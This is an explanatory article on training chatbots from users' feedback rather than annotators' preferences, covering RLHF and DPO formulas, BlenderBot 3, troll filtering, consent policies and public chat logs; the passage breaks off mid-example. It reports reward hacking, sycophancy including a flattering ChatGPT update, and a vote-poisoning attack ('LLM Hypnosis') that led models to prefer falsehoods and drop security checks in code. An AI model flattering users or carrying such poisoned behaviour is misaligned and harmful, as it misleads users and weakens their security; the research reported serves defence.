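# Training chatbots on real user conversations instead of annotators' preferences

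## How preference training works and what changes when users supply the signal

A chatbot starts out as a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict the next word on a large body of text. At that stage it continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, it may produce another about the capital of Germany. Developers correct this with more training. When a task has no single right answer, much of that training relies on people's judgments of which answers are better. These people are usually paid annotators who compare answers under written guidelines. Training a model towards the answers they prefer is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

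Users also judge answers, mostly without meaning to. They press a thumbs-down button, rephrase a question, paste a paragraph into an email, or close the window. A user signal is any such action that a developer treats as evidence of an answer's quality. Several companies and research groups have trained models on such signals, some to supplement annotators' comparisons and some to replace them.

### From comparisons to a trained model

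Text generation has no built-in score like the win or loss at the end of a game of Go. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes text generation as a decision problem with the reward missing, so developers have to construct one from data. RLHF constructs the reward from comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

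Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the training of OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) as the standard recipe. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect roughly 10,000 requests with good answers, mostly written by people, and train the model to imitate the answers. The fine-tuned model then writes several answers to each of a new set of prompts (33,000 for InstructGPT), and annotators mark which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. In the last stage, the chatbot answers another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more probable. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution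 over possible answers.

The link between comparisons and scores is a formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $A$ and $B$, the probability that a judge prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

where $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer $A$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all pairs, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one.

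Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Answer $A$ gives a time and a tip about cold water. Answer $B$ gives the time only after three paragraphs on how eggs are graded. The reward model currently scores them 1.2 and 0.4, and the gap of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.69 that an annotator prefers $A$. If the annotator does prefer $A$, the loss is 0.37 and training widens the gap a little. If the annotator prefers $B$, the loss is 1.17 and training pushes the gap in the other direction more than twice as strongly. The calculation doesn't require either answer to be correct, and the annotator may have picked the less bad of two wrong ones.

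The reinforcement learning stage then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's answers to prompts drawn from a dataset $D$. The right-hand term is the KL penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from which this stage began. $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

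If the reference model gives the two egg answers equal probability, the optimum makes $A$ about 2.2 times as probable as $B$ at $\beta = 1$, and about 3,000 times as probable at $\beta = 0.1$. Because of the exponential, a weak penalty turns a slight difference in score into near-certainty, even when the difference is a mistake. This is why researchers worry about reward hacking, in which a policy raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

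Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, solves the formula for the best policy backwards, so that the score becomes an expression in the policy's own probabilities. The rescaling factor depends only on the prompt and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that needs nothing but pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_c) - s_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big], \qquad s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

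Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $s_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that the policy implies for an answer, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer is now than under the reference model. Before training, the policy and the reference model give the same probabilities, so the logarithm is zero for both answers and the loss on the egg pair is 0.69. Suppose training makes $A$ about 7.4 times as probable as before and $B$ about a twentieth as probable. The logarithms are then $+2$ and $-3$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.47. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, and Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both answers often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further. DPO is attractive for user signals because it accepts a pair from any source, including one that a developer assembled from a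 user's complaint.

### Preference training as it stands in 2026

In an ordinary pipeline, a language model can now pick the better answer instead of an annotator. Lambert estimates that this costs less than a cent per judgment, while a person's judgment costs a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the first documented large-scale use of this method, with a model comparing two answers against a written principle. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result, and developers then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs no preferences. Rubrics fall between model judgments and program checks. They are checklists for a particular prompt, and a judge model marks which items an answer meets.

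Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how much data each stage used in 2024. It used about a million mostly synthetic examples for supervised fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs, and some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers for a final run. Far more of the training effort for later reasoning models went into problems with checkable answers. Some 2026 recipes train separate specialist models and then combine their skills in a single model.

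Developers still use human preferences alongside AI judges and automatic checks. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgments are consistent but carry systematic biases into the model. The leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Even a smaller contract for such data costs about half a million dollars and takes about six weeks to deliver, and buyers expect to discard a good share of the early batches. User signals therefore have to be worth adding to AI judges and automatic checks, as well as to annotators' preferences. They are most useful where no program can check the answer and an AI judge may lack information about what the user wanted.

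### What users leave behind

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines learning from human interaction as improving a model through natural, continuing exchanges with real users, whose messages, actions and requests respond directly to the model's output. Users give some of this feedback explicitly, as judgments. The rest is implicit, and the developer infers it from their behaviour.

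| Form | What the developer records | What stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons and emoji | Thumbs up or down, a heart | The reason for the press |
| Follow-ups | A correction, a rephrasing, a complaint, thanks | Whether the answer failed or the user's aim changed |
| Edits | The user's version beside the model's draft | Whether the user read the untouched parts |
| Copying and sharing | The passage taken, the link sent | Whether the user means to use it or to complain about it |
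| Continued use | Return visits, purchases, cancellations | Which answer, if any, made the difference |

Button presses look like the clearest feedback from users, but they are also the scarcest. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, searched 40,000 sessions from a Chinese AI assistant for signs of displeasure and found only 65 presses of the dislike button. The same sessions contained 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrasings, together more than 200 for every dislike, and 756 "skims", where the user wrote again before anyone could have read the answer. The researchers used simple rules to flag these behavioural signals and a language model to check them. The behavioural signals are more common than dislikes but harder to interpret, since a user who repeats a request for a poem may only want another one.

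Follow-up messages carry more information than button clicks because users can say what to change, as in "shorter, and without the jargon". Jin and colleagues sort follow-ups into new requests, repeated attempts at the same request with or without feedback, and praise. Edits provide even more information because the user supplies the better answer. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats them as the natural feedback of coding and writing assistants. A developer can train the model to imitate the edited text or pair it with the original draft for preference training. The people who use the model later may not share the tastes of those who made the edits.

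Politeness doesn't distort what users do outside the conversation. A user may thank a shopping assistant and then buy nothing. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users during deployment, proposes using the missing purchase as feedback instead of the thanks. Actions can also reveal faults that the user couldn't see at the time, as when a customer returns an item or cancels a booking, but this evidence arrives late.

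All these forms lack things that annotation is designed to provide. An annotator sees two answers, but a user normally sees only one, and a thumbs-down on a single answer does not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can generate the missing second answer, use a training method that accepts single labelled answers, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimization, or occasionally show users two answers side by side, as ChatGPT has done.

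Users also rate answers without guidelines, whereas annotators follow many pages of instructions on priorities and corner cases. A user's thumbs-down can mean that the answer was false, too long, or a refusal that the developer intended. Users always rate answers to their own prompts, while developers can give annotators prompts written by someone else. Lambert reports an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether annotators should ever rate answers to their own prompts, since doing so may encourage sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.

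Most users never rate anything, so developers cannot tell whether they are satisfied or indifferent. Some of the most dissatisfied users leave. In a sample of 2,000 complaints, Hong and colleagues found that more than 83 per cent of the conversations ended immediately after a poor reply to the complaint. The users who do rate replies choose to do so, which means their preferences may not be typical, and collecting more ratings in the same way will not correct any resulting bias.

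### The dispute over the change

Jin and colleagues, who support training on user conversations, argue that annotators judge isolated prompts in an artificial setting and that their ratings reflect their own opinions and habits, whereas users bring tasks they care about. Supporters also argue that user data grow with use rather than with the labelling budget, and that they follow changing needs, while an annotated dataset is fixed once delivered. Conversations also show what a particular person wants, such as step-by-step reasoning in mathematics and quick conclusions in everyday advice, which a pooled ranking averages away. Concerns about annotation extend beyond supporters of user data. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists disagreement among labellers, gaps between what labellers and researchers intend, cost, and the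 failure of fixed public datasets to keep up with new models' answers. User signals help with the last problem almost automatically, because they concern answers from a model now in service.

The most obvious objection is that user feedback is noisy. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, got mixed results when they trained on feedback in chat logs. The content of users' complaints helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute much of the problem to measurement. They compared revised answers written with and without access to the user's feedback. Revisions written with the feedback fixed the problem at issue more often, yet language models acting as judges often preferred the revision that had missed it. Such noise also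 comes partly from how feedback is extracted, so better extraction may reduce it.

Short-sighted feedback is harder to filter out because it can accurately reflect how the user feels. A user who thanks the model for confident medical advice is sincerely pleased, but the advice may still be bad. *Learning through Discernment* proposes trusting a user's verdict only where the user can check the result, which is much easier with a recipe or a line of code than with a legal opinion.

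The remaining objection is that the signal can be gamed. Users can deliberately give false reactions. A more troubling possibility is that the model learns to get good reactions without giving better answers, by flattering users or drawing them into longer conversations. Lambert warns about developers adopting proxies such as viewing time, closed tabs and repeated questions without asking how these measures will behave once a model is trained on them. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed to the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users.

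### Reward, filter or release test

How much these objections matter depends on what the developer does with the signal, and public discussion often runs three quite different uses together.

A signal serves as a training reward when it determines which answers become more probable. An error in the signal then enters the objective directly, where the exponential described above can magnify it. *WildReward* (2026) trained a reward model on user interactions without any annotated preference pairs, and the model matched or beat conventional reward models on several benchmarks. Two of these benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE, rely mainly on human annotation, according to Hong and colleagues, so annotators still influenced the results.

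When user feedback serves as a filter, it only selects conversations, and the training target comes from another source. *TRACE* (2026) describes a detector that weighs signs of dissatisfaction in conversations with AI agents. Explicit signs, such as a thumbs-down, get a weight of 1.0, and implicit ones, such as a rephrasing or a sudden change of topic, get 0.8 or 0.5. Any explicit sign, or a combined confidence of at least 0.7, triggers an analysis of what went wrong in the session. The detector counts abrupt departure as explicit, which is a loose criterion because satisfied users leave too, but a false alarm leads only to one unnecessary inspection. A less obvious risk is that the detector misses failures that users do not notice.

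A release test, also called an A/B test, does not change the model's parameters. The developer randomly assigns users to an old or a new version, compares their reactions, and decides which version to ship. When a chat product asks users to choose between two answers, their choices may be used for training or only to compare models, and Lambert notes that this varies by application. Testing has a milder effect than training, but a company that keeps shipping whichever version scores higher is also slowly and manually optimising the score.

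A judge model built to evaluate chatbots can also be used to train them. Hong and colleagues trained one on about 17,000 likes and dislikes and used it to grade the answers of 26 language models. They ask others to use their released data only for evaluation, but the judge could serve as a reward model without any change. If a developer used it that way, their chatbot's score would rise whether or not it served users better, so the score would no longer be a valid test of that chatbot.

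## Collecting feedback from the public: BlenderBot 3, hostile users and consent

Researchers were training chatbots on the bots' own conversations several years before ChatGPT. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019), from Stanford University and Facebook, describes a "self-feeding chatbot" for small talk. A separate model, trained on 1,000 rated exchanges, estimated from each message whether the human partner was satisfied. If the estimate was high, the system saved the person's message for the bot to imitate. If it was low, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said instead. The researchers then retrained the bot on the saved messages and the suggested replies. Imitating the partner makes sense in small talk, where both sides do the same thing, but it doesn't work for an assistant, because a user who asks for a recipe isn't demonstrating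 how to give one.

In the main test, the bot had to pick the true next line of a conversation from 20 candidates. A bot trained on 20,000 examples of people talking to each other got 30.3 per cent right. Adding 60,000 imitated messages and 60,000 replies to the bot's question raised this to 39.7 per cent. When the researchers started from all 131,000 human examples, the gain shrank from 9.4 points to 1.6. About 20,000 replies to the bot's question helped as much as 60,000 imitated messages, although the bot could have used only about half of those replies word for word. Adding the bot's own replies as examples lowered accuracy from 30.3 to 22.7 per cent, even when the researchers kept only those with high predicted satisfaction.

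In this study, the bot talked with crowdworkers, whom the researchers hired online and told to chat naturally. The workers had little reason to teach it anything false.

### What BlenderBot 3 asked of its users

Facebook, by then renamed Meta, began collecting feedback from the general public in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) describes a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that could search the internet and store facts about the person it was talking to. Any adult in the United States could use it on a public website after accepting the terms. Each of its messages had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. After a thumbs-down, the user picked a reason from a menu: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or other. The bot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Meta planned to retrain the model on this material in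 large batches and to publish the conversations for other researchers. A box on the chat page, ticked by default, gave permission to share the conversation, and users who objected had to untick it.

The team's earlier study, *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), compared kinds of feedback from crowdworkers. Before training on the feedback, a model with three billion parameters gave good responses 49.3 per cent of the time. Training on written comments raised this to 51.3 per cent, and training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised it to 55.5. Corrections to the component at fault, such as a better search query, raised it to 56.7, or 59.1 when combined with the ratings. Feedback on small models also helped the 175-billion-parameter model, so off-policy data were still useful. The released version of BlenderBot 3 was trained on feedback from these crowdworkers, and the public's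 feedback could only affect its successor.

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed about 227,000 conversations that users shared in the first three and a half months. Only 31 per cent of users ever voted, and fewer than 5 per cent of the bot's messages received a vote. Likes and dislikes were about equally common.

To check how reliable the votes were, the team had three crowdworkers rate each message in a sample. The crowdworkers rated 89.7 per cent of the liked messages as good, compared with 82.5 per cent of those without a vote. They disagreed with users much more often about dislikes, finding nothing wrong with 38 per cent of the messages that users had marked as off topic, 46 per cent of those marked inappropriate and 53 per cent of those marked nonsensical. Some of these users may have been careless or malicious,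 but others may have been right, since they knew what they had wanted from the bot and the crowdworkers had to guess.

The team called a conversation adversarial if an automatic safety classifier flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages, and about a quarter of conversations met this threshold. Crowdworkers rated 45.5 per cent of the human messages in adversarial conversations as good, compared with 75.4 per cent in the others. The gap was smaller for likes, where crowdworkers agreed with 81 per cent in adversarial conversations and 92 per cent in the others. Many people who insulted the bot apparently still voted honestly, so discarding everything from rude users would also lose usable feedback.

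### Finding the users who teach badly on purpose

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how to separate "helpers" from "trolls". They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using labels from simulated users who each supplied about ten. The classifier's error rate was 4 per cent when all the users were helpers, and 31 per cent when half were trolls who reversed most of their labels.

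The filters tested all look for labels that conflict with the rest of the data. To find them, the developer splits the data into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and has it predict the labels in the part left out. Removing individual labels that conflicted with the predictions cut the error from 31 to 19 per cent. Removing every label from users with many conflicts cut it only to 23 per cent, because even trolls label some messages correctly. Doing both cut it to 12 per cent, close to the 8 per cent a perfect filter would have achieved.

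Another of their methods gives each label $x$ a trust score that also depends on the user's record:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{f}_{\text{other}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the label the user chose, $\bar{f}_{\text{other}}$ is the average of that probability over the same user's other labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the model gives a surprising label a probability of 0.3. If the probabilities of the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.6. If they average 0.2, it is 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.5, the developer would keep the label in the first case and discard it in the second, so the method can keep an unusual opinion from someone who is otherwise reliable.

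These filters failed against what Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls", who submit only disguised unsafe messages and mark them all as safe. The error was 21 per cent without a filter, and every method that removed or corrected suspicious labels raised it to 28 per cent or more. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the model could not learn that the labels were wrong.

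The researchers also tried the trust score on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3. With it, they identified poor messages more accurately than with a method that judged each message alone. The data contained no votes, however, so it remained unknown whether the method could detect dishonest voting in a real deployment.

### What the retrained model gained

BlenderBot 3's successor, BlenderBot 3x, learned from the public through a reward model that classified each message as good or bad. Xu and colleagues first trained the reward model on 94,428 user votes, and it matched the test labels 80.7 per cent of the time. Removing the votes of users who too often disagreed with the model's predictions raised this to 82.0 per cent. A reward model trained on only 22,928 crowdworker ratings reached 88.8 per cent, and combining the two sources gave 89.2. The test somewhat favoured the crowdworkers, because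 annotators had also labelled the test messages, but the public's votes still added little to the crowdworkers' ratings. The final reward model used both sources and existing safety datasets.

Next, the reward model labelled the bot's messages in the logs as good or bad, including the great majority that nobody had voted on. The team trained the chatbot to imitate the good messages in the usual way, and used a method called the Cringe loss for the bad ones. At each word of a bad message, this method samples another word that is likely under the chatbot's own predictions, and trains the chatbot to give that word a higher probability than the one in the message.

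Tests on a three-billion-parameter version show why the intermediate reward model mattered. The team measured the share of answers that the reward model rated good and the overlap in wording with answers written by experts. Training directly on users' votes raised the share rated good from 83.3 to 85.1 per cent but lowered the overlap score from 16.5 to 15.2. Labelling all the messages with a reward model trained only on those votes raised the figures to 89.5 per cent and 16.8, and using the full reward model raised them to 90.4 per cent and 17.5. The overlap score is more informative, because the reward model was also used to choose the training examples.

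Crowdworkers rated 94.4 per cent of responses from the full-size BlenderBot 3x as good after it had been through three rounds of training, compared with 85.3 per cent for BlenderBot 3. Over 957 conversations, members of the public gave a thumbs-up to 3.47 per cent of the new model's messages and 2.12 per cent of the old model's, and a thumbs-down to 1.40 per cent and 1.63 per cent respectively. Crowdworkers also found less nonsense in the new model's responses. Users complained of nonsense slightly more often than before, but the number of complaints was small.

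Learning from these ratings did not make the bot safer. In the most hostile conversations, the smaller model's share of safe replies fell from 64.2 to 59.8 per cent. The team fixed this by writing templates in which the bot declines a sensitive subject, and by training the model on when to use them and when not to. The share of safe replies then rose above 99 per cent. BlenderBot 3x therefore depended on annotators and developers for its original conversation data, most of its reward model's accuracy, its safety training and its main evaluation.

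### Poisoning a model through votes

Many of BlenderBot 3's hostile users could be identified by their abusive messages. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) considers a less conspicuous attacker, who can only write prompts and vote on the answers, like any other user. This attacker cannot write the text the developer trains on, but can word a prompt so that the model sometimes produces a falsehood, and then vote for it when it appears. If the developer trains on those votes, the model can become more likely to produce the falsehood when other people ask ordinary questions.

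The researchers ran most of their experiments on Zephyr-7B, an open model, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which learns from single labelled answers. When the model had to choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, it picked the false one 65 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to about 81 per cent. General knowledge scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would not notice the attack.

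A large volume of honest feedback gave little protection. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and does not counteract them. If so, an attacker does not need many more votes as a service grows.

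These results come from multiple-choice questions, and the attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. At the usual doses, its answers about both the animal and the news reverted to what it had learned before the attack. Even in a preliminary run where half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, it produced the falsehood only 16 per cent of the time. The exception was code, where the model left out a security check in 60 per cent of its open-ended solutions after the standard dose of 200 examples. The researchers' explanation is that the model could already produce the insecure pattern and the attack only had to make it more likely, whereas the animal was new to the model. The attack also had less effect under DPO, at 11 per cent on multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent in open answers, although the researchers describe the two methods as comparable.

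The only defence in these experiments was diluting the attacker's votes with ordinary feedback. The researchers could not test the safeguards of commercial systems, and they contacted major providers about the problem. A trust score for each user might catch one account that casts hundreds of similar votes, but it would probably do worse if the attacker spread those votes over many accounts.

Random mistakes are much less dangerous than coordinated ones. *SAFER* (2025) reversed between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the preference labels used to train a reward model. Random reversals made little difference. Reversals aimed at safety-related examples damaged the model's judgment of safety but left its judgment of ordinary chat largely intact. An attacker would need access to the dataset, which ordinary users don't have. The same technique can also help developers find and remove bad labels. None of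 these filters is designed for honest users who reward a manipulative answer, a case researchers have studied with simulated users.

### Permission to train on chats

BlenderBot 3's visitors knew they were using a research prototype. They agreed not to mention personal information, and they could see the sharing box throughout the conversation. WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, also relied on users agreeing to have their chats published. People usually use commercial chatbots to get something done, and the company sets out its right to train on their chats in its terms and settings.

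King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined 28 documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six now appear to train on consumer chats by default. Anthropic, the last to change, had previously trained on these chats only if users opted in. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, published on 28 August 2025, gave existing users until 8 October to accept the new terms and choose a training setting. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic presents the change as giving users a choice, while King and colleagues classify it as a switch from opt-in to opt-out. The new policy applies only to new or resumed chats, and it extends storage from 30 days to five years for users who allow training.

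OpenAI trains on chats from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans unless the user switches this off, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. Google users can choose in their activity settings whether Google may use their Gemini chats to improve its AI, and the default storage period is 18 months, according to Google's *Gemini* privacy page. The table's rows for these three companies draw on their own pages and on the comparison by King and colleagues, while the other rows draw only on that comparison.

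| Company | Training on consumer chats | Storage | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | User chooses at sign-up or in a pop-up | Up to 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off | Incognito chats, deleted chats, business accounts |
| OpenAI | On unless the user opts out | Some chats indefinitely | Temporary chats, business and education accounts |
| Google | On unless the user changes the activity setting | 18 months by default, 3 years for chats that people have reviewed | Users aged 13 to 18, unless they opt in |
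| Microsoft | On unless the user opts out | Not indefinite as a rule | Signed-in users under 18, contents of uploaded files |
| Meta | On, with no clear way to opt out | Indefinite | Private messages on its other products |
| Amazon | Possible under a notice in the chat window | Indefinite | None specified |

Opting out of training does not always cover feedback. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out presses a thumbs button, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic also reserves the right to use material that users submit through its thumbs buttons, and it may use chats flagged for safety review to train its safeguards. Users may think they are only commenting on one answer, when they are also giving the company permission to use the conversation that led to it.

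OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on data from their business products by default, and King and colleagues found this to be typical. They describe it as a two-tier system, in which consumers have to ask for the privacy that organisations get automatically.

### What training on chats can expose, and whom it leaves out

Chats are unusually revealing because people explain their circumstances. King and colleagues give the example of a person with HIV, who may tell a chatbot about the diagnosis and how they became infected. Of the six companies, only Microsoft had policies that described removing names, addresses and other identifying details from chats before training. Even that may not be enough, since the rest of a conversation can still identify someone, and language models are good at making such inferences.

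Company staff or contractors may also read the chats. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* reproduces a message in which Google warns Gemini users that "humans review some saved chats to improve Google AI". Even when users turn off the activity setting, Google still uses human reviewers to help protect its service and the public. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contractors reviewing chats for Meta. The contractors said they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one user from the material.

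The longer a company stores conversations, the more a leak can expose, and users cannot fully withdraw their data once training has begun. If a Claude user deletes a chat or turns training off, Anthropic leaves the data out of future training. The data remain in training runs already under way and in finished models, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*.

Letting people opt out protects them, but it can make the remaining data less representative. Suppose 80 per cent of users leave training on, and 60 per cent of these prefer short answers. Among the 20 per cent who opt out, only 30 per cent prefer them. The true figure for all users is 54 per cent, but the developer will measure 60 per cent however many conversations it collects. The error is the share of users who opted out multiplied by the difference between the groups, here $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$. The developer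 could correct it by giving more weight to users who left training on but resemble those who opted out, though it would need to know something about the people who opted out.

King and colleagues compared policies but did not measure who opts out. People who discuss their health, legal troubles or confidential work have the most obvious reasons to opt out. Excluding business accounts also removes much professional use, so a model trained on consumer chats may learn more about homework and hobbies than about office work.

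BlenderBot 3 offers some evidence of how much the mix of users can vary. Before the launch, Meta ran a small trial with visitors who came through advertisements. They were much less hostile than the people who arrived after press coverage, and they talked much less about divisive politics and Meta itself. In commercial chatbots, the rule on thumbs buttons also skews the training data. Users who have opted out mostly enter the data through the conversations they rate, which are likely to be the ones that especially pleased or annoyed them.

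## What logged conversations reveal about answer quality

Companies rarely publish their users' conversations, so outside researchers mostly study two public logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each holds about a million conversations, and neither comes with users' ratings, so researchers have to judge whether an answer was good from what the user wrote next.

### Two logs and the people in them

Both logs come from websites that offered free access to language models. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. One used GPT-3.5 and the other GPT-4. Visitors needed no account, but they had to accept a data agreement and confirm that the researchers could publish their chats. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team collected 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. About 22 per cent of the addresses were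 in the United States, 16 per cent in Russia and 10 per cent in China. In a sample of English conversations, 62 per cent opened with a request for creative writing or similar help, and 7 per cent with a coding question.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains conversations gathered between April and August 2023 from a website where visitors could talk to one of 25 models or compare two side by side. Visitors consented by accepting the terms of use. Almost half the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an open model, because it was the site's default. Coding and software were the most common topics. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models. Their feedback is hard to interpret, since a tester who writes "that's wrong" may only want to see whether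 the model backs down.

Neither group of users resembles the general public. Zhao and colleagues expect that most of their visitors worked in or around information technology, and links on Reddit brought in particular communities. Anonymity probably attracted people with requests they wouldn't make under their own names. Two automatic classifiers between them flagged 10.5 per cent of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. Some of the traffic isn't ordinary conversation. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring the logs, shows a large cluster of WildChat users generating prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical messages, probably sent by scripts. A later release of WildChat has such large spikes in activity that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the conversations from before September 2024.

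Researchers therefore clean the logs before using them, though their methods differ. Jin and colleagues removed the Midjourney prompts. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) left out conversations with adversarial or explicit content. This removes many of the users whose feedback is least trustworthy, but also some conversations in which a model should have refused.

### How often users react

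Estimates of how often users give feedback range from under 10% to over 90%, even within WildChat. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify every user message in the multi-turn conversations as a first request (27.07%), a new request (40.40%), a renewed attempt with feedback (26.51%), a renewed attempt without feedback (4.77%), or praise (1.25%).

Other researchers counted different kinds of user reactions. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 LMSYS conversations and looked for explicit reactions to an answer. Liu and colleagues labelled every follow-up in a small sample and included requests that only imply something was missing, such as asking for a label on a plot's vertical axis. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, had GPT-4 check WildChat messages against a list of signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction.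 *WildReward* sorted a sample of follow-ups into negative, neutral and positive.

| Study | What it counted | Criticism or renewed attempts | Praise or satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | All user messages in multi-turn WildChat conversations | 26.5% with feedback, 4.8% without | 1.25% |
| *WildReward* | 10,000 WildChat follow-ups | 17% | 1% |
| Shi and colleagues | 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations | 9% contain some | 4% contain some |
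| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 223 multi-turn LMSYS conversations | 92 cases | 9 cases |
| Liu and colleagues | 179 follow-ups in 34 WildChat conversations | 92%, including praise | Rare |

Part of the spread comes from how feedback is counted. A first message cannot be feedback, and leaving it out raises the 26.5 per cent in the first row to 36 per cent. Counting messages also gives more weight to long conversations, where users mostly revise. Someone who sends thirty messages to adjust a short story counts thirty times, but would count once if conversations were counted instead. According to Jin and colleagues, renewed attempts with feedback account for 83 per cent of user messages after the fifth turn.

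The rest comes from what counts as feedback. Suppose a user reads a chapter and writes, "Now make the villain funnier." This could be a complaint about a dull villain or the next step in the work. It counts as feedback under a broad definition, but a cautious classifier would label it neutral. Studies can also disagree on whether a signal is positive or negative. *WildReward* treats a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive because the user is engaged, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat a request for clarification as mildly negative because the answer should have been clear.

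The studies agree that praise is scarce. Don-Yehiya and colleagues later searched the whole LMSYS log automatically and found 173,859 pieces of feedback, about 15 negative for every positive one. They point out that correcting a model helps the user get a better answer, whereas thanking it brings no practical benefit. A developer who trains on such logs therefore learns much more about what went wrong than about what went right.

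### From a complaint to a training example

Suppose a user asks for a packing list for three days of hiking in October. The assistant lists forty items, including a tent and a stove. The user replies that this won't fit in a 30-litre bag and that they are sleeping in huts. The assistant cuts the list to fifteen items, and the user writes, "Great. When does it get dark there?"

The first step is to detect the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Mixtral, an open language model, each conversation and descriptions of five kinds of feedback, and asked it to copy out the words that expressed any of them. A script then discarded any passage that did not appear in the user's messages. In the packing conversation, the model should copy out the complaint about the bag and the word "Great", but not the question about nightfall.

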